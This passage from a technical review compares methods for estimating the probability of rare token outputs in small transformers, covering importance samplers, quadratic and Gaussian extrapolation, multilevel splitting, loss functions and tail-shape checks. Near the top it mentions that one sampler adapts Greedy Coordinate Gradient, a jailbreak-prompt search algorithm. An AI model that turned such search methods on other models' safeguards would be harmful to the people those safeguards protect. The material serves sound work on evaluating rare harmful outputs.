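3. Propose a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient suggests would raise the logit.
4. Accept or reject the replacement by a rule that makes the chain visit prompts in proportion to $q(x)$ in the long run.

Alignment Research Center notes that the proposal adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that jailbreak a model.

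Both samplers favour prompts that raise the target's logit, even when those prompts raise a strong competitor's logit by just as much and so leave the target's margin over it unchanged. If the target doesn't have the highest logit on any sampled prompt, the estimate is exactly zero. If a sampler finds only one of several kinds of successful prompt, its estimate will usually be too low.

### The loss and the calibration

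Wu and Hilton score each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$D(p, \hat p) = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the reference probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. The loss is zero for an exact estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold error costs the same at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. It also penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

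| Size of error | Loss if too low | Loss if too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 times | 94.4 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 times | 992 | 5.91 |

The version above is from Parulekar and Liu. A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's summary swaps the letters, which would penalize overestimates more than underestimates.

An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore calibrate the estimates before scoring them. They replace each raw estimate $\hat p$ with $A\hat p^{\,C} + B$, and fit $A$, $B$ and $C$ to the reference probabilities separately for each method and distribution. A raw estimate of zero then becomes $B$. To limit overfitting, they report leave-one-out losses, where they calibrate each token's estimate with constants fit to the other tokens.

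A method whose estimates were exactly 1,000 times too low for every target would score almost perfectly after calibration, because $A$ would correct the error. The calibrated loss therefore measures how well the estimates reflect which targets are rarer than others, and by how much, rather than whether an evaluator could trust the raw number.

Predicting the same probability for every target provides a baseline for comparing the methods' losses. Under this loss, the best constant is the arithmetic mean of the true probabilities. If those probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, their mean would be about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and the average loss about 2.39. Wu and Hilton measured slightly higher losses for their constant, between 2.49 and 2.62.

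### Results after calibration

Their average losses over the eight input distributions were as follows.

| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | **1.37** | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | **1.65** |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | **1.48** |

GLD's loss was only 3% to 5% lower than the constant's, while the better importance sampler's was 36% to 45% lower. QLD's loss was between the two on every model, though its advantage over the constant shrank from 32% with one layer to 18% with four.

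ITGIS was the best method on the 1-layer model but became steadily less accurate as models got deeper. This fits the explanation that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. MHIS was roughly as accurate with four layers as with one.

Even the best-scoring methods make large errors. A method would have an average loss of 1.4 if, after calibration, every estimate were either 10 times too high or 3.7 times too low.

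Results also differed between input distributions, which the averages don't show. On the 4-layer model, GLD beat both QLD and ITGIS on the hexadecimal strings and on the patterned prompts that pair letters with words. The hexadecimal result is based on fewer targets than the others, about 135 judging from the totals Parulekar and Liu report for the same benchmark. GLD may have won on the patterned prompts partly because ITGIS fails there in the larger model. Parulekar and Liu found that the uncalibrated loss of ITGIS on those prompts rose from 26 with two layers to 940 with four. In his talk, Hilton said the scores varied widely because some input distributions are much easier than others.

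These importance samplers are also fairly simple. Alignment Research Center suggests that more advanced methods, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have performed better, but its researchers did not implement any because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. One reason is that importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the rare output. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, no known sampler could find a prompt that produces a particular hash, but an evaluator could easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

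### Errors that differ between tokens

The fitted formula may be far from the raw Gaussian tail, so GLD's poor score doesn't directly test that tail. The score doesn't show how large the raw error was, or whether the Gaussian understated or overstated the typical target.

The fitted formula nearly reproduces the raw Gaussian tail when $a = 0.71$ and $b = -2.6$. If that tail had been accurate for nearly all targets, the fit could have used those values and achieved a loss close to zero. The score rules this out, assuming that Wu and Hilton's fits found good parameters. On average, the raw tail must have done no better than GLD, apart from a small allowance for overfitting.

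The fit could also have removed an error that all the targets shared. Suppose the margin of every target had a skewness of 0.1, and that Cramér's first correction gave its tail exactly. Targets with probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ would then have measured distances from about 4.6 to 6.8, and the raw Gaussian estimates would be 5 times too low at $10^{-5}$ and nearly 200 times too low at $10^{-9}$. But with $a = 0.61$ and $b = -3.6$, the GLD formula would match the true probabilities to within about 20% across this range. A 20% error adds only about 0.02 to the loss, so the average loss would be close to zero rather than 2.4.

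Sampling error in $z$ cannot explain the difference either, since it changes the Gaussian probability by only about 10%. The main error must therefore differ from token to token, even with the same model and input distribution.

If the Gaussian-equivalent distances were spread evenly from 4.26 to 6.00, their standard deviation would be 0.50. A method would have to predict the distance with an error well below 0.50 to do much better than a constant. GLD barely did better than a constant, so the gap between measured and Gaussian-equivalent distance probably varies between tokens by about half a standard deviation, even after the best correction common to all tokens.

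Small differences in shape could produce this. The first correction gives a gap of about $\gamma z^2/6$, which is $4.5\gamma$ at $z = 5.2$, so two targets whose skewnesses differ by 0.1 would have gaps that differ by 0.45. Clusters of prompts and changing competitors could have the same effect, because both depend on the target. An evaluator would need the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each target's margin, as well as its reference probability, to separate these causes. The published losses do not include these margin statistics.

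### The re-evaluation without calibration

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu objected that the calibration uses the true probabilities of rare outputs, which an evaluator doesn't have in practice. They repeated the comparison on raw estimates for QLD, ITGIS and MHIS but not GLD, so the raw accuracy of Gaussian extrapolation on this benchmark remains unpublished.

To score zeros without calibration, they designed the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*. For a single target, with their optional extra weight on rarer targets switched off, it is

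$$L(p, \hat p) = p^{\alpha - 2}\int_p^{\hat p} (t - p)(t + \delta)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small shift $\delta$ keeps the loss finite when $\hat p = 0$. The factor in front makes the loss for a given relative error nearly the same at every probability. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor give the same loss, apart from the effect of the shift. That loss is about 3.0 for a tenfold error, 16.2 for a hundredfold error and 59 for a thousandfold error.

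Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the public QLD code. The routine that searches for the shortest accepting vector should ignore tiny violations of a constraint, but it counted points just inside a boundary as violations. With the correction, QLD performs better than in Wu and Hilton's published scores, so the table of calibrated results probably understates how well the method performs.

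The paper's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), breaks the rare event into a sequence of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and sets a threshold at the margin that about 40% of them exceed. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold. It repeats this with a higher threshold each round until the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions. A probability of $10^{-5}$ takes about 13 rounds, and $10^{-9}$ takes about 23. The random moves follow an assumed distribution of activations, and the estimates depend on how heavy its tails are.

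The average losses were as follows.

| Loss | Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ($\alpha = 1.5$) | 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67.3 | **17.3** |
| | 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 53.7 | **50.8** |
| | 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47.0 | **27.6** |
| Harsher on underestimates ($\alpha = 2$) | 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | **7.87** | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | **2,017** | 20,500 |
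| | 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | **857** | 4,547 |

The two importance samplers, which led after calibration, are now the worst methods on all three models. Parulekar and Liu found that they often fail to produce the target and so return zero. Under the symmetric loss, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 for a target with probability $10^{-9}$, 330 at $10^{-7}$ and 3,400 at $10^{-5}$. A rough calculation from the reference counts suggests that always returning zero would give an average loss of about 600; ITGIS did no better than that on the 4-layer model.

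The two studies' rankings do not contradict each other. Even when a sampler fails on some targets, its results still indicate which targets are likely to be more common, and calibration against known probabilities replaces each zero with a sensible guess. Without known probabilities, an evaluator cannot make that correction and should record that the search failed, not that the output is impossible. In both studies, ITGIS did better than MHIS on the 1-layer model and worse on the 4-layer model.

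The samplers' losses depend heavily on $\delta$, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. When Parulekar and Liu varied $\delta$ over four orders of magnitude, these losses fell steeply as it increased. The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS changed much less.

QLD, by contrast, usually overestimates. At $\alpha = 2$, its average loss on most combinations of model and distribution was between 3 and 6. If all its errors were overestimates, its estimates would typically be about 50 to 1,000 times too high. The much larger averages on the 2-layer and 4-layer models come from a few distributions, mainly the hexadecimal strings, where very low estimates must have produced huge losses. On the 2-layer model, a single estimate of zero for a hexadecimal target with a probability near $8 \times 10^{-7}$ would be enough to explain QLD's average.

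This bias explains why the ranking changes with the loss. Under the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS does better than QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and about as well on the 2-layer model, where GA-AMLS does badly on hexadecimal strings. It also does better on all three models under squared error of the logarithm. QLD does better under losses that heavily penalize underestimates, because it rarely underestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor of catastrophic risks might prefer QLD's overestimates, while a user for whom false alarms are a serious problem might prefer GA-AMLS. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target, and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance samplers.

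None of these raw estimates is accurate in absolute terms. Guessing $10^{-7}$ for every target in the benchmark would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, so the average symmetric loss could not exceed 16.2, and every average in the top half of the table is higher than that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods, because the guess works only if the answer lies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which only the benchmark's design guarantees, and because a few very large errors can dominate an average. Still, it shows how much of the apparent accuracy in calibrated scores can come from knowing the right range in advance.

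Parulekar and Liu also ran QLD and GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated runs for the same token gave similar estimates, with a typical standard deviation in the base-10 logarithm of at most 0.04 for QLD and 0.10 for GA-AMLS. Between tokens, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm was 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS. Even if an evaluator corrected QLD's average bias for a given model and distribution, its estimates would still typically be off by a factor of 4 to 60. These results directly measure how much QLD's error varies between tokens, whereas for GLD this variation has to be inferred from the failure of the fit.

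### Rarer targets and noisy references

According to Parulekar and Liu, the standard error in the reference probabilities is 48% at $10^{-9}$, 15% at $10^{-8}$ and 4.8% at $10^{-7}$. This noise matters for individual targets but hardly affects the calibrated averages. On the benchmark's mix of targets, reference noise would give a perfect method an Itakura–Saito loss of about 0.02, compared with 1.37 for the best published average.

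Noise matters more when methods perform similarly, so Parulekar and Liu grouped the targets by how often each appeared in the $2^{32}$ reference prompts. The table shows the symmetric losses for the 1-layer, 2-layer and 4-layer models, in that order.

| Reference count | Approximate probability | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | $1.2$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 139 / 108 / 95 | 18 / 18 / 19 |
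| 20 to 50 | $0.5$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 96 / 76 / 72 | 19 / 17 / 16 |
| 50 to 200 | $1.2$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 73 / 51 / 45 | 16 / 21 / 12 |
| 200 to 2,000 | $0.5$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 34 / 36 / 33 | 21 / 28 / 20 |
| 2,000 or more | above $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 14 / 15 / 10 | 13 / 89 / 31 |

QLD becomes much less accurate as the targets become rarer. Its average losses correspond to errors by a factor of roughly 50 to 90 in the last row and 2,500 to 5,000 in the first. The errors in the first row are far too large to attribute to noise in the references, and the scatterplots show that they are mainly overestimates. Any noisy method would show some increase of this kind, because its estimates tend to be too high for the rarest targets in a selected range.

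GA-AMLS's advantage is largest for the rarest targets and disappears for the most common targets on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 or 50 reference hits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD under the symmetric loss. It still won on all three models among targets with 50 to 200 hits, where the reference error is at most about 14%, so noisy references cannot explain the whole advantage.

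## Do heavy-tailed activations explain the errors?

The errors of GLD and QLD differ from token to token, and the published scores alone are not enough to explain why. One possible cause is that activations take extreme values more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Parulekar and Liu provide the most direct evidence, because their estimator, GA-AMLS, requires the user to choose a distribution for the activations. They could change that distribution and see how much the estimates depend on its tails.

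### Multilevel splitting in activation space

GA-AMLS is a form of multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied to image classifiers. It writes one small probability as a product of larger ones. For a margin $m$ and rising thresholds $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \cdots < L_K = 0$,

$$P(m \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(m \ge L_k \mid m \ge L_{k-1}).$$

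GA-AMLS first runs the model on 65,536 random prompts, records the final activations before normalisation, and whitens them. The user chooses a distribution $\pi$ for the whitened activations. By default, each of the 512 coordinates is an independent Student t variable with 5 degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, and infinitely many give a Gaussian. The rounds of discarding and copying described earlier start from 2,000 of the recorded activations, and in each round every activation in the population takes 900 small random steps.

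Without the random steps, the population would soon consist of copies of a few activations. Each step proposes

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $h$ is a step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. An acceptance rule like the one in MHIS then keeps the activations in line with $\pi$. The gradient pulls each activation back towards typical values, and only the rising threshold moves the population towards the target. At 6 units from the centre, the pull on a coordinate is 6 under a Gaussian but only 0.88 under a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, so heavier tails let activations stay much further out.

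With perfect mixing, the method gives an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under $\pi$, but that probability may differ from the target's probability under real prompts. Parulekar and Liu list three sources of error: a wrong $\pi$, too few random steps, and extreme activations that no prompt produces.

### The tail-thickness test

Parulekar and Liu varied the tails of $\pi$ on the 2-layer model. They used 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions, ran each token once, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The results for the hexadecimal strings were as follows.

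| Tails of $\pi$ | Share at least 1,000 times too low | Tokens out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | about 0% | 0 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% | 1 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% | 6 |
| Gaussian | 92% | 11 |

If the choice of $\pi$ made no difference, a split as uneven as 1 and 11 tokens would occur by luck only about once in 10,000 tries. But the choice mattered much less on the Python prompts ending in a colon and on the English words. Hexadecimal strings are also the hardest case for GA-AMLS on this model. With default settings, its average symmetric loss on them was 273, compared with 7 to 29 on the other seven distributions.

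The researchers had seen a similar pattern when they tuned the method on only the four development distributions, using 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which ordinary sampling can measure. Configurations with a Gaussian $\pi$ had a median loss 5.12 times higher than matching ones with a Student t. The Student t did consistently better across all four distributions and all three model sizes, so the Gaussian's disadvantage isn't limited to hexadecimal strings. The tail-thickness test could easily miss a smaller disadvantage elsewhere, because an estimate 500 times too low doesn't count as a failure.

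Poor mixing probably does not explain the worst estimates. The method adjusts its step size to accept about 57% of proposed steps, and acceptance rates stayed near that level even in runs whose final estimates were far too low. In representative runs, the margin's correlation with its earlier values mostly disappeared within 9 to 13 steps, so 900 steps gave roughly 70 to 100 nearly independent values per round. These checks would not detect slow movement in directions that barely affect the margin. The gradient-guided steps do matter, since replacing them with a plain random walk raised the median tuning loss 2.1-fold, even with twice as many steps.

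### Heavier tails or a wider spread?

Parulekar and Liu don't report rescaling the distributions for the test, so the ones with heavier tails were probably wider too. In the published algorithm, each Student t coordinate has a scale of 1, so its variance is $\nu/(\nu-2)$ for $\nu$ degrees of freedom. That is 3 with 3 degrees of freedom, 1.67 with 5, and 1.25 with 10. Of the distributions tested, only the Gaussian matches the whitened activations' variance of 1.

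A simplified case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a target has one competitor and wins when the activation lies more than 6 units out in a particular direction. The table gives the target's probability of winning under different assumptions, using 5 degrees of freedom for each Student t. Values marked "about" come from a one-big-jump approximation.

| Assumed distribution of each coordinate | Direction lies along one coordinate | Direction uses all 512 equally |
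|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Gaussian, variance 1.67 | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Independent Student t, variance 1.67 | $9.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Independent Student t, rescaled to variance 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

A heavy tail raises the probability enormously when one coordinate determines the outcome, even after rescaling. When all 512 coordinates matter equally, their tails largely average out, and most of the increase comes from the extra variance. In that case, a Gaussian with variance 1.67 gives nearly the same probability as the Student t, about 1,700 times the original estimate. Extra variance alone, with no change in the shape of the tails, could therefore bring an estimate that was 1,000 times too low close to the true probability.

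The results on hexadecimal strings therefore show that a Gaussian with variance 1 gives distant activations too little probability, but not whether real activations have heavy tails. Repeating the test with Gaussians of variance 1.25, 1.67 and 3 would help separate the effect of larger variance from that of heavier tails.

The test also counted only underestimates. A distribution with tails that are too heavy could score 0% while giving estimates thousands of times too high, so the score for 3 degrees of freedom does not show that this setting describes the activations best. Parulekar and Liu call their default of 5 degrees of freedom a tuned compromise rather than a universal optimum.

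### Coordinates that are extreme together

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the independent coordinates with a multivariate Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, in which extreme values tend to occur together. One way to generate it is to divide a vector of independent Gaussians by a single random number. When that number is small, every coordinate grows at once. As *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) notes, the coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, and the distribution looks the same in every direction.

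A joint tail of this kind stays heavy even in directions that combine many coordinates. In the simplified case above, a target 6 units away would have probability $9.2 \times 10^{-4}$ in any direction, including one that weights all 512 coordinates equally. In that equal-weight direction, independent coordinates with the same variance would give about $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

In the experiment, the joint tail reduced the share of severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings from 8% to 0%, while the colon and English prompts stayed at 0%. That reduction is a change in one token out of 12. A result of 1 in 12 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, so the data cannot establish that the joint tail helped.

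Dependence between coordinates could also explain why Wu and Hilton's QLD usually overestimates the target's probability. If coordinates are extreme together, a large component along the target's direction usually comes with a large remainder, which may raise a competitor's logit above the target's. QLD pairs the large component mostly with ordinary remainders, so the target has the highest logit too often. Parulekar and Liu likewise connect the overestimates to heavy-tailed structure that remains after whitening, but no published experiment isolates this mechanism.

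A joint tail is a less convincing explanation for GLD's errors. If it were the only departure from a Gaussian and each target had one competitor, every margin would have the same shape after standardising, and the probability would depend only on $z$. GLD's fitted formula could then correct most of the error. A rough calculation with 5 degrees of freedom gives an average loss below 0.5, but measured losses are about 2.4. Something that differs between targets must also contribute, such as changing competitors or margins that depend on different coordinates.

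### Clusters and dominant contributions

Activations pooled from different kinds of prompt can look heavy-tailed even if no single kind has heavy-tailed activations. The multivariate Student t is a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads, so groups of prompts whose activations vary by different amounts could produce the same pattern.

Differences in the mean have a similar effect. In the earlier example where 1% of prompts formed a cluster near zero, the pooled margin has an excess kurtosis of 1.8, which matches a Student t with about 7.4 degrees of freedom. Fitting that distribution gives a probability of $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ for a target whose true probability is $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$. This estimate is about 60 times too high, while the Gaussian one was 4.5 million times too low. An evaluator could easily conclude from the improvement that the margin had heavy tails, when the real cause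 was a small group of unusual prompts.

Parulekar and Liu did not fit separate distributions to clusters of prompts, so their experiments cannot distinguish clusters from heavy tails. They also did not report how each target's margin depends on the 512 coordinates, so their data don't show whether a few coordinates dominate. This matters because in the simplified case, with independent Student t coordinates of variance 1.67, the probability at the same distance differs by a factor of more than 400 depending on whether the margin uses one coordinate or all of them.

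### Measurements in larger models

Researchers have measured activations in much larger models while studying quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. They often report kurtosis because extreme values make quantization harder. *DartQuant* (2025) found an excess kurtosis of 87.69 in activations from Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026), kurtosis rose with depth and reached 271 by layer 11, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. At that layer, the largest 1% of channels (individual activation dimensions) accounted for 55% of the total squared activation, up from 15% at the embedding layer.

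These kurtosis values could arise even if every channel were Gaussian, simply because some channels vary more than others. Suppose 99% of channels are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and 1% are Gaussian with standard deviation 10. Pooling all their values gives an excess kurtosis of 73.5, not far below the value for Llama 2 7B, and the high-variance 1% of channels hold half of the squared activation. If instead 0.3% of channels had a standard deviation of 19 and the rest had a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis would be about 272 on the scale where a Gaussian has 3, which is close to the value at layer 11. Whitening would equalise the variances and remove the effect.

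Some channels are also large without varying much. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes values hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation that occur at a single token position and barely change across inputs. A constant channel shifts every margin by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the tail of the margin's distribution across prompts. But it can greatly increase kurtosis computed across the elements of one activation vector, which is how *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) defines it. For example, a vector of 511 standard Gaussian values and one constant value of 100 has a kurtosis of about 460.

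In *Learning from Students* (2024), Dotzel, Chen and colleagues fitted Student t distributions to the weights and activations of 30 neural networks. The activation fits averaged 2.98 degrees of freedom for Llama 2 7B, 4.51 for BLOOM-7B and 5.91 for OPT-1B. They chose 5, the most common value overall, which is also Parulekar and Liu's default. However, they fitted the values in each activation tensor rather than whitened coordinates across prompts, and they judged the fits by the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Like the Berry–Esseen bound, that gap depends mostly on the centre of the distribution, so it is of little use for judging probabilities near $10^{-9}$.

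Measuring kurtosis separately for each channel avoids pooling channels with different variances. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports per-channel values above 30 in Qwen2.5, a standard transformer, with the highest in the attention projections. Values stayed below 10 in several models that replace standard attention with linear alternatives. These measurements are better evidence than pooled kurtosis that some individual channels have heavy tails, but they concern internal activations rather than the margin of a target token.

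Other measurements look closer to Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) examined the hidden states that enter a transformer's feed-forward layers and found them approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. That approximation would be good enough for many purposes, but a rare output may depend on those outliers.

Tail shape also depends on how developers build and train a model. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* reports that architectural changes reduced the kurtosis of some activations by orders of magnitude. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained with a different optimiser on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. A tail shape measured on one model may therefore not apply to another of the same size. Parulekar and Liu report results only for transformers with 1 to 4 layers, and they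 say nobody has tested whether their Student t distribution is adequate at modern scale.

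## Which checks place an output in a range?

Heavy tails, clusters and single dominant contributions can all make a Gaussian estimate wrong. An evaluator with one target and one input distribution can narrow down the cause with four checks:

- the size of the skewness and kurtosis corrections
- the accuracy of the same extrapolation on commoner events
- the response of the target's logit to tilted inputs
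- the source of the margin in near misses

The tools behind these checks come from published papers, but no published work combines the checks into a procedure. The combination, the numerical thresholds and the invented examples rest on arithmetic and have not been tested.

### Skewness and kurtosis corrections

The evaluator measures the margin's $z$, skewness $\gamma$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$ on ordinary prompts and puts them into Cramér's first two corrections, $\gamma z^3/6$ and $(\kappa - 3\gamma^2)z^4/24$. At $z = 6$ these equal $36\gamma$ and $54(\kappa - 3\gamma^2)$, so the first correction doubles the tail probability when the skewness is only 0.019. If the margin has no skewness, an excess kurtosis of 0.013 also doubles it.

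With 65,536 prompts and a nearly Gaussian margin, the standard errors of the measured skewness and kurtosis are about 0.010 and 0.019. At $z = 6$, the skewness and kurtosis values that matter are about as large as these standard errors.

| | $z = 4.26$ | $z = 6.00$ |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness that doubles the tail | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Excess kurtosis that doubles the tail | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| 95% sampling error of the corrected estimate, 65,536 prompts | factor of 1.8 | factor of 8.5 |
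| Prompts needed to reduce that error to a factor of 2 | 44,000 | 620,000 |

Adding more cumulants does not help, because each correction adds sampling error to the exponent of the estimated probability. For a nearly Gaussian margin measured on $n$ prompts, the correction from the $j$th cumulant has a standard error of about $z^j/\sqrt{j!\,n}$. At $z = 6$ with 65,536 prompts, this is 0.3 for skewness, 1.0 for kurtosis, 2.8 for the fifth cumulant and 6.8 for the sixth.

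The check can therefore reveal a bad Gaussian fit, but it provides little evidence that a fit is good. The sum of 36 token positions had a skewness of 0.44, more than 40 standard errors from zero, so an evaluator would notice the problem at once. A measured skewness of zero at $z = 6$ is much weaker evidence, and it cannot rule out a cause of harm too rare to appear in the sample.

Comparing the sizes of the two corrections is another check. The second correction was 45% as large as the first for the 100 exponentials at $z = 6$, where the corrections helped, but it was larger than the first for the 36 positions, where they did not help.

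### A contrast: wide random networks

Someone who knows a network's weights and input distribution can sometimes calculate cumulants without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. These simple networks alternate matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function. The method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer, up to a chosen order $K$. For wide networks, the method's mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in each layer.

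To test rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks 256 neurons wide and replaced the last nonlinear function with a threshold that returned 1 for inputs above 3 and 0 otherwise. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. The relative error was under 30% at probabilities around $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, a hundred times lower than that many samples could resolve. The method beat every alternative down to probabilities of nearly $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$.

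One alternative was a Gaussian extrapolation from the sampled mean and variance, much like GLD. Calculating the mean and variance by cumulant propagation instead of sampling them made little difference, so Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extrapolation's error to the missing third and higher cumulants. Adding a sampled third cumulant improved the estimate, and a calculated one improved it further. When the probabilities were small enough, none of the methods did much better than an estimate of zero.

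These results resemble the moderate range. Each threshold applies to a weighted sum of 256 activations, and a probability of $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ corresponds to a Gaussian distance of 4.6 standard deviations. Dividing that distance by $\sqrt{256}$ gives a ratio of 0.29. For the language-model benchmark, the same ratio was 0.73 to 1.90, using the number of input positions instead of the number of activations.

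The form of the correction may explain part of the failure further out. To leading order, the expansion that Wu and colleagues use multiplies the Gaussian tail by $1 + \gamma z^3/6$, while Cramér's formula multiplies it by $e^{\gamma z^3/6}$. If $\gamma z^3/6$ is 3, the factors are 4 and about 20.

An evaluator cannot assume that a trained transformer behaves like a random network. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks, and they suggest that a method for trained ones may have to treat part of the weights as structure that training has selected. Their method also does worse in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The benchmark transformers are 512 dimensions wide, but if the activations all respond to the same few tokens, they are not 512 independent contributions.

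### Commoner events

The evaluator can also test the extrapolation on target tokens whose probabilities are known. Tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ are suitable. Wu and Hilton tuned their methods on 100 tokens from this range, as did Parulekar and Liu. A run of ten million prompts produces about 100 hits for a token with probability $10^{-5}$, which gives a relative standard error of about 10%. The same run covers every token, because each model call produces all the logits.

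For each token, the evaluator compares the measured $z$ with the Gaussian-equivalent distance. If skewness is the main problem, the gap between them should grow roughly as $z^2$. A gap of 0.1 at a probability of $10^{-5}$, which makes the Gaussian estimate 1.6 times too low, would grow to 0.2 at $10^{-9}$ and make the estimate 3.5 times too low. Faster growth suggests that higher cumulants matter or that the prompts are a mixture of different kinds.

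A good result on more common tokens does not guarantee a good result on rarer ones. The importance samplers still often returned zero for the rarest targets, though Wu and Hilton think that tuning on more and rarer tokens would have helped moderately. Errors also differ greatly between tokens, so the average gap may not apply to the token of interest.

An evaluator can avoid that last problem by studying the same token at lower thresholds. If the margin is Gaussian, about 66 of 65,536 prompts should have margins at least 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and about 6.6 should be at least 3.72 above it. Much higher counts mean the upper tail is too heavy for the Gaussian formula, and much lower counts mean it is too light.

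### Tilt curves

Ordinary prompts reveal little about the distribution beyond 4 standard deviations. Tilted prompts reach further. MHIS already tilts the input distribution $\pi$ by the target's logit $\ell_t$, with a strength $\theta$ equal to one over its temperature. Its sampling distribution $q_\theta$ has the normalising constant $Z(\theta) = E_\pi[e^{\theta \ell_t}]$. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the tilted prompts with the identity

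$$Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{E_{q_\theta}[e^{-\theta \ell_t}]},$$

which holds because the factor $e^{-\theta \ell_t}$ cancels the tilt and leaves $1/Z(\theta)$.

The logarithm of $Z(\theta)$ is the logit's cumulant generating function. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log Z(\theta) = \frac{E_\pi[\ell_t\,e^{\theta \ell_t}]}{Z(\theta)} = E_{q_\theta}[\ell_t],$$

the average logit on the tilted prompts. If the logit has mean $\mu_\ell$, standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$, skewness $\gamma_\ell$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa_\ell$, then

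$$E_{q_\theta}[\ell_t] = \mu_\ell + \sigma_\ell^2\theta + \frac{\gamma_\ell\,\sigma_\ell^3\theta^2}{2} + \frac{\kappa_\ell\,\sigma_\ell^4\theta^3}{6} + \cdots$$

For a Gaussian logit, every term after the second is zero. The evaluator can therefore run the sampler at several strengths, plot the average logit against $\theta$, and look for a departure from a straight line. The plot requires only the averages, not $Z(\theta)$.

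The curve is much more sensitive than cumulants from ordinary prompts. At $\theta\sigma_\ell = 6$, a skewness of $\gamma_\ell$ raises the average logit by $18\gamma_\ell$ standard deviations. With 1,000 independent tilted prompts, an evaluator could detect a skewness of about 0.004 at two standard errors, while with 65,536 ordinary prompts the smallest detectable skewness is 0.02.

Wu and Hilton ran their samplers at nine temperatures from 0.2 to 5, which correspond to strengths from 5 down to 0.2. They used these runs only to choose the temperature with the lowest loss, but the average logit at each temperature would have given a tilt curve.

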